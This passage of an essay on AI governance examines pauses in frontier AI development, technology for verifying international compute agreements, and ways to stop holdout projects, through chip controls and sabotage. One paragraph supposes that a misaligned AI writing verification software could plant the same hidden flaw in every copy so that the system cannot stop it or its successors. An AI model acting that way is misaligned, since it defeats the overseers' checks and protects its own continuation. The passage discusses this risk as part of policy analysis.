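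In the prisoner's dilemma that headline refers to, everyone would be better off cooperating, but each participant gains by defecting whatever the others do. So companies can agree that a slower race would be safer and still keep racing. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling this a substantial delay, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as the sequel to a September essay in which he called for a slowdown. Six weeks is about 1% of the delay in Plan A, but Anthropic accepted it without a promise from anyone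 else.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may surpass people and have safeguards in place before each further step, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Their proposal resembles Plan A's rising limit on capabilities more than MIRI's halt. It would also need some way to decide whether the safeguards were good enough, the same judgment that makes Plan A hard to check.

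Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. An American law could matter abroad even without a treaty. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written by the same team as Plan A and published in August, says it may be better to begin with domestic regulation and then seek international coordination. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese developers make much of their progress by building on American work, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, a pause by the United States alone might gain more time than the six months that Scher and colleagues expect.

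China's willingness is harder to judge. Plan A expects China to want a deal because it is behind and fears what the United States might do with superintelligence. The plan's critic thinks a confident, rising power may not believe that a lead of about eight months threatens it. Kokotajlo answers that if China does catch up, the United States will have more reason to want a deal. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai summarizes a report that concludes a pause by one laboratory would achieve little. The report proposes that leading laboratories in several countries stop together, provided there is an effective way to verify that each has stopped. The article is an academic summary and doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, but American officials would probably insist on the same condition.

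## AI-designed technology for verifying agreements

American and Chinese officials would both want evidence that the other side had stopped, but nobody can yet provide evidence of compliance with rules about what data centers may compute. If an AI designed equipment that could provide it, the equipment might help end the acute risk period by making an agreement possible. If people could also check the equipment, it would be a counterexample to point 30 of Yudkowsky's list, where he denies that an AI could produce anything pivotal that people could check and then safely use.

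New ways of verifying agreements have previously changed what governments were willing to sign. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that better methods for verifying missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and eventually made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

The AI company employees who wrote to the US government in July 2026 wanted tools of this kind. Fortune reports that their letter said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the government to support an international effort to develop them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since endorsed the letter as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

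### What inspectors need to find out

Inspectors have to establish where a country's AI chips are and what those chips are running. Finding undeclared chips is a separate problem. Inspectors can locate the declared ones by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras. MIRI thinks such inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology.

Chips could also prove their own location. Light travels 3,000 kilometers in a hundredth of a second, and no signal is faster. If a server sends a chip a coded message and gets a reply within that time, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away, because the signal had to go there and back. Several servers in different places can narrow the location down further. But MIRI warns that today's chips aren't secure enough to stop a well-resourced government from faking the replies.

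Finding out what the chips are running is harder, because most chips that can run a model can also train one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of evidence, each of which could reveal a violation even if the others failed.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Which programs the chips ran | Countries may not trust the chips' suppliers |
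| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips matches the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblowers | Any kind of violation | It depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Any kind of violation | Some people lie well |
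| Intelligence agencies | Any kind of violation | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

Power meters illustrate how one layer can support another. Suppose a data center's meters show that its chips did about 100 units of work in a month, but the owner's records account for only 70. Inspectors would know to ask about the other 30, though the meters can't show what they were for. MIRI cautions that indirect clues like these are hard to rely on when someone is trying to cheat.

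### Following one computation

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how inspectors could combine network taps with re-computation. The design, a working paper from MIRI, assumes that the data center's owner and the inspectors work for hostile governments with the best hackers in the world. The owner wants to keep its models and its customers' data secret, and the inspectors want evidence that the owner can't forge. A single question to an AI model would go through these steps:

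1. The question reaches a group of servers through a fiber-optic cable, and the model's answer leaves the same way. A tap receives a copy of everything that passes.
2. The tap turns each batch of data into a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Anyone who has the original data can compute the same hash, but nobody can recover the data from it.
3. The tap sends the hashes to the inspectors, and a splitter in the cable gives the owner an identical copy. The owner computes the hashes independently to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
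4. The owner keeps the original data, along with a list of what each series of hashes represents.
5. Some time later, the inspectors pick hashes at random, including one from this question. The owner has to enter the original data into a sealed-off set of computers inside the data center. If the data is missing or produces a different hash, the owner has failed the check.
6. At least three groups of computers run the computation again. The owner trusts one group, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the last. Each group tests whether the declared model really gives that answer, and then whether the agreement allows that model and that use.
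7. If the groups agree, a very short result goes to both governments. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and people investigate.

The re-computation has to match exactly, which is difficult because computers round numbers as they add. If a computer keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. AI models do billions of additions, so the computers in the sealed room must do them in the same order as the original chips. Cankaya argues that owners can record the information this requires with little overhead. Most of it, such as the type of chip and the software version, stays the same from one question to the next.

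Harack and colleagues describe a similar scheme in which the countries build one data center that both have verified and that can analyze secret data without exposing it. A shared site would mean fewer rooms to guard, but owners would have to send their sensitive data there. In Cankaya's arrangement, the data never leaves the owner's building. Every monitored data center would need its own sealed room, though the room might hold only three racks of computers.

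### How many records to check

Inspectors would have to rerun only a small fraction of the work. Suppose a prohibited training run leaves 300 records, and each has a 1% chance of being checked. The chance that inspectors miss all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of checking at least one. If the run leaves 1,000 records, they are almost certain to check at least one.

The same calculation gives the number of records to check at a data center. If 1% of the records are prohibited, checking 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the data center produces a million records or a billion. If only 0.1% are prohibited, it takes about 3,000 checks to have the same chance.

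These figures hold only if a check always identifies a prohibited record. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching the run by checking 300 records falls from 95% to about 78%.

False alarms are also a problem. Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of computations a day. If it screened 5 million and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would raise five false alarms a day. The agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every alarm as a deliberate violation, but if they got used to ignoring alarms, they would miss a real violation. The parties would need to test the system thoroughly and agree in advance on how to investigate alarms.

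By Cankaya's standard, verification succeeds if cheating isn't worth the risk, meaning that the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss is greater than the expected gain. This is reasonable for most treaties, but a government that expected superintelligence to give it permanent dominance might gamble on a 5% chance of escaping notice. The inspectors would also have to catch the run before it finished, since finding it in last year's records might be too late. If the run left 100 records a day and the inspectors checked 1% of records as they arrived, they would have a 95% chance of catching it within three days.

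### Readiness and cost

Nobody could deploy the full system today. Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-center computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately used pessimistic assumptions, such as that AI methods improve rapidly and that developers can spread training over many small data centers. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, but they expect countries could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers have done much more work. Whistleblower programs and interviews need the least preparation.

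Cankaya wants a system that governments could deploy within weeks or months, built mostly from parts already on sale, but many problems remain unsolved. For example, engineers still have to work out how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and whether the taps can copy the fastest signals inside a data center without disrupting them.

In Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, two companies describe early tests they are running. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines taps and re-computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, which should make the findings more credible than those from a company's own tests.

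IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. More are interested in it, since *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on the subject in May.

Early research is cheap by AI industry standards. IFP puts a single advanced server at hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack at more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes at perhaps tens of millions. It recommends that government, industry and philanthropists form a consortium to arrange shared test hardware and, eventually, a complete data center whose work outsiders can verify. The consortium would also run philanthropically funded competitions that reward teams for cheating on mock agreements without getting caught. Plan A estimates that treaty verification would cost single-digit billions of dollars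 at first and then 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data center. Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept a system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, preferably less than 1%.

Governments could make a cruder agreement before this technology is ready. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to switch their data centers off and use inspectors and satellites to confirm it. Better tools would let them switch the data centers back on. Treaty verification technology therefore matters most to plans like Plan A, in which AI development continues under supervision. It matters somewhat less to MIRI's draft, although the draft would also let existing models run in monitored facilities.

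Companies could adopt verification before governments do. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. An American company might accept an American auditor, but rival governments would need verification methods they could both trust. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss how the two countries could develop such methods and conclude that finding arrangements acceptable to both will take more research and testing.

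### What AI has contributed so far

AI has already helped build one relevant tool, FlashProve, which Anthropic released on November 2, 2026. It is a prototype for proving which model produced an answer. The company that runs the model first publishes a fingerprint of it. Each answer then comes with a cryptographic proof that the fingerprinted model produced it, and the proof reveals nothing about the model's internal numbers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI.

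Proofs like these could eventually replace the sealed room, because inspectors would not need a device that handles the owner's secrets. The obstacle has been the computation they require. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the best proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model, citing work from 2024. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model. It produced proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters at about 110 tokens (word fragments) a second, or roughly nine seconds for 1,000 tokens. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours.

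These proofs take little enough compute to be used for random checks. If an agreement let proofs use 1% of a data center's compute, the owner could prove about one answer in 9,500, even at the higher overhead. A data center that answered 10 million questions a day could then prove about 1,000 of them, enough for a 95% chance of catching at least one prohibited answer if 0.3% of all answers were prohibited. But FlashProve covers only running models, and a proof about one answer doesn't show what the other chips were doing, so inspectors would still need taps or meters to look for undeclared training.

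Anthropic's AI model Claude helped build FlashProve. According to Constantin, Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team wrote the most important security guarantees as proofs that Lean could check. This is a small, real case of people relying on an AI's work without having to trust the AI. It doesn't refute point 30, though, because the announcement names eight human authors, some from universities with strong cryptography groups. Claude sped up work that experts understood, and nothing suggests it supplied an idea they could never have had.

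AI can also do some of the inspecting. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which a version of Claude read a data center's power use, temperatures and other measurements, and judged whether the chips were training a model or running one.

AI could also write the software for taps, along with proofs that the software does nothing but compute hashes. It could further reduce the computation that cryptographic proofs require, or search a design for weaknesses before anyone installs it. People could confirm all of these contributions with a proof, a measurement or a demonstration.

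### If engineers could build it without AI

A defender of point 30 can concede all this and ask whether AI is necessary. If engineers could build the system by themselves in a year or two, AI would only speed up the work. The system would then be something people could already make, and Yudkowsky exempts such technology from his argument.

Faster design could still determine whether an agreement comes in time. Suppose, for illustration, that two of the five years Harack and colleagues allow go to design and three to manufacturing, installation and hostile testing. If AI made the design work ten times faster, the whole project would take 3.2 years. If a dangerous AI were four years away, people would finish in time only with AI's help, and they would still have spent three years manufacturing, installing and testing the result. If it were three years away, they would be too late even with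 that help.

In that first case, people could check the technology but could not have produced it in time, which counts against Premise 1. This would help the critics' case only a little, since governments could probably save as much time by hiring more people. The field has 50 people, and even if it grew twentyfold, it would still be tiny next to the companies it is meant to monitor. For now, treaty verification seems to be held back more by neglect than by the limits of human ability.

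### If only an AI could design it

A device that human engineers could not have designed is the harder case. Rival governments would have to trust it with their security, knowing that the AI that designed it might have deliberately included a flaw.

Nuclear inspectors have long faced a version of this problem. They needed instruments that could confirm a warhead was real while revealing almost nothing about how it worked. Cankaya describes two. CIVET analyzed radiation readings on simple hardware, using software that the parties developed jointly, and gave inspectors only a yes or a no. TRIS used custom hardware that did a single logical operation. The parties could trust these instruments because each contained so little to inspect.

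Researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Researchers have also shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacturing and leave changes that are nearly impossible to see under an electron microscope.

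Governments already reject complicated devices designed by people they don't trust, and they would reject an AI's complicated device for the same reason. Cankaya's system doesn't need a processor that both countries trust. Each country uses its own computers and compares the results, and the only parts that both must trust are simple ones such as the splitter, which can be two strands of glass fused together. Either country could take a splitter to a laboratory without notice and cut it open.

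This suggests that a useful AI invention would be an instrument nobody had thought of, but simple enough for physicists in both countries to understand completely. They could test it on known cases, take apart randomly chosen copies and build their own. As with many mathematical proofs, the design might be very hard to find but fairly easy to check.

Yudkowsky's air conditioner example is still a reason for caution. A device that looks simple might depend on a physical effect that people haven't discovered, and tests on known cases wouldn't reveal a flaw that appears only in rare conditions. This is less of a worry with fused glass than with a new material, because people understand glass well. Governments could refuse any design that relied on unfamiliar physics, though they might have to give up the best designs.

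AI could also weaken the system by making its parts too similar. Suppose each of the three groups of computers in the sealed room has a 1% chance of containing a hidden flaw that lets a violation through. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three groups have one is one in a million. If the same AI wrote the software for all three, the chance could be close to 1%, because it might have put the same flaw in each. A misaligned AI would have a motive to do this deliberately, since the system might keep it or its successors from running. Governments could reduce this danger by using different AIs and having people write the smallest and most important parts, but they would lose some of the time that using AI had saved.

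Most of the remaining work doesn't appear to need superhuman insight. It consists largely of installing taps, reproducing calculations and testing enclosures, and today's AI systems can already help with some of it. Because these systems are much weaker than a superintelligence, there is much less reason to worry that they would plot to sabotage a treaty.

Simple instruments are best at verifying simple rules. They could help establish how much computing a training run used, but not whether a new training method is dangerous or whether a customer is using a model for something forbidden. Cankaya would leave such judgments partly to AI inspectors, and then governments would have to trust an AI's opinion as well as its engineering. Even when a rule is simple, verifying that a country follows it doesn't establish that the rule achieves its purpose, as Baker and colleagues point out. If negotiators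 set the computing limit too high, a data center could pass every check while training a catastrophic AI.

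## Whether stopping holdouts needs superhuman capability

Monitoring declared data centers does not stop a developer who never declares one. Such a developer is a holdout, meaning a state, company or group that keeps developing dangerous AI when others have agreed to stop. If only a superhuman AI could stop holdouts, no agreement could end the acute risk period without such an AI, and people would again have to rely on an AI's plan that they might be unable to check.

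Other governments would have to find the holdout, keep chips and skilled people away from it, and then either deter it from continuing or disable it. They already try to do this with arms dealers and nuclear programs, with mixed results. Yudkowsky was pessimistic because he thought people face opponents "on roughly the same level". That is true of one AI company facing another, but a small country facing the United States and China together is in a much weaker position.

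### Finding a hidden project

Large AI projects are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100 server draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, so 500,000 chips would need about 700 megawatts, most of the output of a typical nuclear reactor. Sixteen H100s would need only about 22 kilowatts, less than the average use of twenty American homes, and satellites are unlikely to detect them. Newer chips do more computing with the same power, which makes a project that needs a given amount of computing easier to hide.

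Governments would also have sales records. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project expects customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, to help trace most chips outside the giant data centers. The project estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo similarly puts about 99% of the compute that matters for AI in large data centers that countries could declare.

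Experience with export controls is less encouraging. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had nevertheless brought in chips with the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

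Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first started with the nearly 300,000 H100e that indictments and news reports alleged had been diverted or gone missing, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by the amount each seemed to sell. The median estimates, 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, agree fairly well. But the first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI thinks could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

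Even Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on December 3 that smuggling is happening, though he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Investigators often see only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that reached Hong Kong and China through other Asian countries. The largest indictment alleges that $2.5 billion worth was diverted.

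Inspectors might miss much less under a treaty. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and the Chinese government had no duty to help Americans look for them, whereas under Plan A both governments would audit chip factories and customers. But a government that wanted to cheat could hide chips before the agreement began, and it would know more than any smuggler about what inspectors were looking for.

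### Denying it chips and people

An undetected project still needs hardware that very few companies can make. MIRI's notes on its draft agreement describe the supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. Those plants need machines that print tiny circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of these machines. Two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips require.

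Governments can therefore block a holdout at several points. If they control who receives ASML's machines, the holdout can't build an advanced chip factory, and if they control the existing factories, it can't buy new chips. Astral Codex Ten argues that establishing this control would be easy because the important designers and factories are all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of them. The two governments could order the companies to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. A holdout that wanted its own supply would have to secretly rebuild an industry that took some of the world's best engineers decades to develop.

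China could do more without outside help than any other country except the United States. It has its own chip designer, Huawei, and its own chipmaker, SMIC. Restricting the chip supply chain would therefore be much less effective against China than against a third country that the United States and China cooperated to stop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) also warns that new American rules increase the number of high-end chips available to China, and that the licensing conditions are difficult to enforce once the chips arrive.

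Controlling the supply chain does little about chips a holdout already has, although chips wear out. A commenter on Plan A thought most would break after about five years, but a researcher on MIRI's treaty team knew of no good estimate.

Skilled people are harder to count, but there are few of them. MIRI's team estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. One member guesses that if the best 500 stopped working on frontier AI, progress in algorithms would slow to about a third of its present rate. Governments could keep track of 500 people by ordinary means, though doing so would be intrusive. Tracking researchers will matter less as AI systems take over more of the research.

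One reader of MIRI's proposal asked how anyone would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence, since cartels are rich and have long evaded governments. A member of the MIRI team replied that the problem resembles keeping weapons of mass destruction out of the wrong hands. Governments would crack down on chip smuggling, and most of the few people with the necessary skills would be under strong pressure not to help. The comparison is reasonable for now, because a cartel would need both chips and experts.

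### What Plan A expects a hidden project to achieve

The AI Futures Project has modeled a Chinese project that begins diverting chips a year before the agreement, assuming that the United States enforces Plan A competently. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

Other figures from the same work can seem to conflict. In one branch of the story, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100e when the world has about 200 million, or 0.25%. A separate median estimate is 1.5 million H100e, which doesn't account for the chance that somebody detects the project. If governments locate 98.5% of chips, the remaining 1.5% would be 3 million H100e out of the same 200 million, so the 1.5% and the 1.5 million are different estimates. The 500,000 and 1.5 million figures lie within the 80%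 range, and 3 million is slightly above it.

The group estimates that a tenfold cut in compute makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower. If so, a shortage of compute would greatly slow a hidden project. The open projects would use about half of the 200 million H100e for AI research, so a hidden project with 500,000 H100e would have 1/200 as much as they have combined. If the same relation holds over that range, its intelligence explosion would take about 60 times as long. The table extends this simple extrapolation, which is not the group's own model, to the other two figures.

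| Hidden compute | Share of 200 million H100e | Time needed if the open projects would take a year | Time needed if they would take three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 0.25% | 62 years | 15 years |
| 1.5 million H100e | 0.75% | 26 years | 7 years |
| 3 million H100e | 1.5% | 15 years | 4 years |

Astral Codex Ten reports the group's own calculation that a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade. That estimate fits the slower case in the table but not the faster one. Nobody knows how fast an intelligence explosion would be, so the margin could be much smaller than it looks.

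The estimates also assume that the hidden project doesn't get much better algorithms, which is partly why Plan A tries to slow work on algorithms. The plan originally relied on open publication for some of that slowdown, because companies have less reason to invest in ideas they must give away. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a co-author has since conceded that most of the slowdown will have to come from regulation. The group says its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain quite uncertain, and it has asked for more research.

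Plan A estimates a less than 10% chance that a hidden project would both stay undetected and progress fast enough, and concludes that such a project wouldn't be worth attempting. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog disagreed, arguing that China might gain from signing the agreement and cheating even if its hidden project failed, because the agreement would still have slowed the United States.

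Even without that benefit, a 10% chance of success deters a government only if it would lose enough by failing. If the government values success at *G* and loses *L* if it gets caught or falls behind, the project is worth attempting whenever 0.1*G* > 0.9*L*, or *L* < *G*/9. Ordinary sanctions might be too weak to deter a government that hoped for permanent dominance.

A hidden project could matter more if everyone else had stopped completely. A commenter proposed dismantling the whole chip industry, and a member of the group replied that 100,000 hidden chips might then give a country a real advantage, whereas under Plan A a country with only that many would be far behind. The commenter answered that a secret AI would also have less to work with, because there would be no huge data centers or robot factories to take over. It would have to build them, and others would notice. The commenter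 conceded that this wouldn't help against a superintelligence able to build "invincible nanobot-armies in a basement".

### Threatening sabotage

If governments can't keep chips away from a holdout, they can threaten to destroy the chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers already face this threat from one another, and called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, if one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centers. A state that expected this would have less reason to make the bid.

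Attackers probably wouldn't need superhuman AI to stop holdouts. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study that found relatively cheap attacks could disable today's leading data centers for months.

Critics have good reasons to doubt that MAIM would be stable. As with Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction, rivals might misjudge whether an intelligence explosion had begun. A state that feared sabotage might also bury its data centers, scatter them or hurry to finish before anyone acted. Destroying the chips wouldn't destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere or the researchers' knowledge of how to train it. If the target had nuclear weapons, the attack could start a nuclear war.

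A treaty could make the threat clearer by setting a limit that everyone can recognize. MIRI's draft lets countries move from diplomacy and sanctions to destroying AI infrastructure if a holdout won't stop. A member of the team expects leaders who really feared extinction to warn any country refusing monitoring that they would destroy its data centers if necessary, even at the risk of military retaliation.

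That depends on leaders taking the danger very seriously. If they do, they may also be too afraid of superintelligence to build it in secret, as the commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip industry argued. Another commenter replied that fear doesn't remove the temptation. Two frightened governments would agree on a lower cap for AI, but each could still gain an advantage by secretly going a little above it.

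### What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq, before it started operating. Iraq responded with a larger, secret program to enrich uranium. Iraq still had no bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991, and international inspectors then dismantled the program. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought one closer, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material under inspection.

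Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them, and estimates of the delay to its nuclear program range from a few months to about two years.

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a 12-day war. American officials' estimates of how long this delayed Iran's nuclear program again ranged from a few months to about two years. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, apart from one at Isfahan that inspectors have yet to see. The delay didn't resolve the dispute, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that strikes hit nuclear facilities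 again in a new war that began eight months later, in February 2026.

The 2025 attack also left other governments knowing less about Iran's program. By November 2026, Iran still hadn't let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency's estimate of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium dates from June 13, 2025. The agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size or location. An attack on a holdout's data centers could likewise make any surviving chips harder to find.

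None of these attacks required superhuman capability, and all did serious damage. But only the Iraqi program clearly ended, and ending it took a war followed by inspectors with wide access. Governments may also be unwilling to attack. North Korea was able to test a nuclear bomb in 2006, even though its opponents had far stronger armed forces, because attacking it could have started a terrible war.

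AI data centers are in some ways easier targets than nuclear sites. The largest need enormous supplies of power and cooling, and if governments control the chip factories, a holdout can't easily replace what it loses. But a holdout that builds a misaligned superintelligence may leave nobody able to respond, whereas if a country builds a bomb despite repeated attacks, others can still try to deter its use. Delays of a year or two are therefore useful only if governments can keep repeating them or use the time to reach a more lasting solution.

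### When less hardware is enough

Finding, denying and attacking a project all get harder if dangerous AI can run on less hardware. According to the estimates in the first section, algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given capability every two to eight months. Those rates come from a period when companies could experiment freely. An agreement would slow progress, but perhaps not enough. A member of MIRI's team cites early research which found that about two-thirds of recent AI innovations were developed and tested with less computing power than 16 H100s. Much of that work could continue under limits on chips.

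Researchers often can't tell whether an idea works on large models until they have tried it on one, so limits on large training runs should still slow them. The same MIRI researcher suggests letting monitored data centers use only approved methods for larger runs. A project with its own hidden chips could still test new methods.

A holdout might also train an AI on computers spread across many places, but this method is still weak. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), the largest successful decentralized training run reached about 0.1% of the scale of frontier models, and even that used specialized AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, far too many for anyone to use secretly.

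That protection is temporary. If the compute needed for a dangerous AI falls by a factor of three each year, a thousandfold gap closes in a little over six years, even if decentralized training doesn't grow. The number of consumer devices is also growing, and at current rates their total computing power will double by the mid-2030s. Plan A's response would be to limit production of these devices or redesign them so that they couldn't train AI. Either would be ordinary regulation, but it would cover far more companies than today's rules on AI chips.

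A holdout can start from an open-weight model that others have already paid to train. The best one is about three months behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, and in October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models from 2030, but it wouldn't try to track down existing ones, and governments couldn't recall every copy if they tried. If open-weight models stay this close, a delay in signing an agreement would give every future holdout a better model to start from.

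New hardware could also make present controls obsolete. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog expects that by 2030–35, analog computers could run models as large as today's best on about 20 watts. This is speculative, and running a model takes much less computing than training one. But if training became similarly efficient, governments could no longer rely on tracking electricity use or controlling Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

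### How the holdout's size and the time available matter

Ordinary police, intelligence and customs work should be enough to stop most criminal groups and small companies today, because these groups need scarce chips and experts. A country without an advanced chip industry is harder to stop, since it can protect a project on its own territory. The United States and China together could cut off its chip supply, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, destroy its data centers. That might mean a war, but it wouldn't require technology that people don't understand.

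If the holdout is the United States or China, ordinary power may not be enough to stop it. Each has its own chip companies and nuclear weapons, so the other can't reliably deny it chips or safely destroy its data centers. A superintelligence might find a way to disable a great power's AI projects without starting a nuclear war. But its plan would depend on secret weapons, the reactions of frightened leaders and probably new technology, and the people checking it would have no safe way to test it. This is much like Yudkowsky's plan to burn all GPUs, and his pessimism about checking such plans seems justified here. Only an agreement between the two countries looks both strong enough and possible to check.

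For smaller holdouts, the main question is how long they will remain too small to be dangerous. Suppose that training a catastrophic AI takes *R* times as much compute as a holdout can supply in a year, and that the compute required falls by a factor of *a* each year. If the holdout gets no more chips, it will be able to train the AI within a year after

*t* = log *R* / log *a* years.

The table gives *t* for three invented values of *R*. The first rate of progress is what today's rate would be if restrictions on research cut it to a third, as in the MIRI researcher's guess about the top 500 people. At the last rate, the compute needed halves every two months.

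| Compute needed, compared with the holdout's yearly supply | Progress cut to a third (*a* = 1.44) | Threefold yearly fall (*a* = 3) | Halving every two months (*a* = 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 6 years | 2 years | 7 months |
| 1,000 times as much | 19 years | 6 years | 1.7 years |
| 100,000 times as much | 31 years | 10 years | 2.8 years |

Restricting research matters more here than finding every chip. If the compute needed to build a dangerous system falls threefold each year, cutting a holdout's chip supply by a factor of 100 gains about four years. If restrictions slow that progress to a third of its rate, the same cut gains about thirteen. In the right-hand column, even a tiny holdout becomes dangerous within three years, and no inspection system is likely to keep up for long.

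Governments could no longer stop holdouts by human means once a few dozen common chips could train a catastrophic AI. They would then have to watch nearly every computer and every capable researcher on Earth, and missing one could be fatal. AI systems of roughly human ability might help them keep up for a while, for example by comparing sales records with electricity use. After that, governments might need something like Yudkowsky's machines, or an aligned superintelligence that could defend against others. If the United States and China are willing to act together, Premise 2 (that people have no plan they could carry out now to end the period) is therefore more convincing as a prediction about the 2040s than as a claim about 2026.

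## Legitimacy as a reason to prefer plans the public can understand

If the United States and China could stop every other developer, more than six billion people in other countries would have to live with the result. Even if they could read the agreement, they could still ask what gave two governments the right to make it. They would have even more reason to ask this of a company that acted alone on a plan only its AI understood. So people may want a plan they can understand for the sake of legitimacy as well as safety.

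### A right to decide

Legitimacy is a right to decide for other people, which those people have reason to accept. It differs from legality, because apartheid laws were valid under South African law even though most of the people they governed had no vote. It also differs from popularity, since a judge has the right to acquit a defendant the public hates. Success can't create the right afterwards either. Someone who breaks into a house and fixes the boiler has helped the owner, but had no right to enter.

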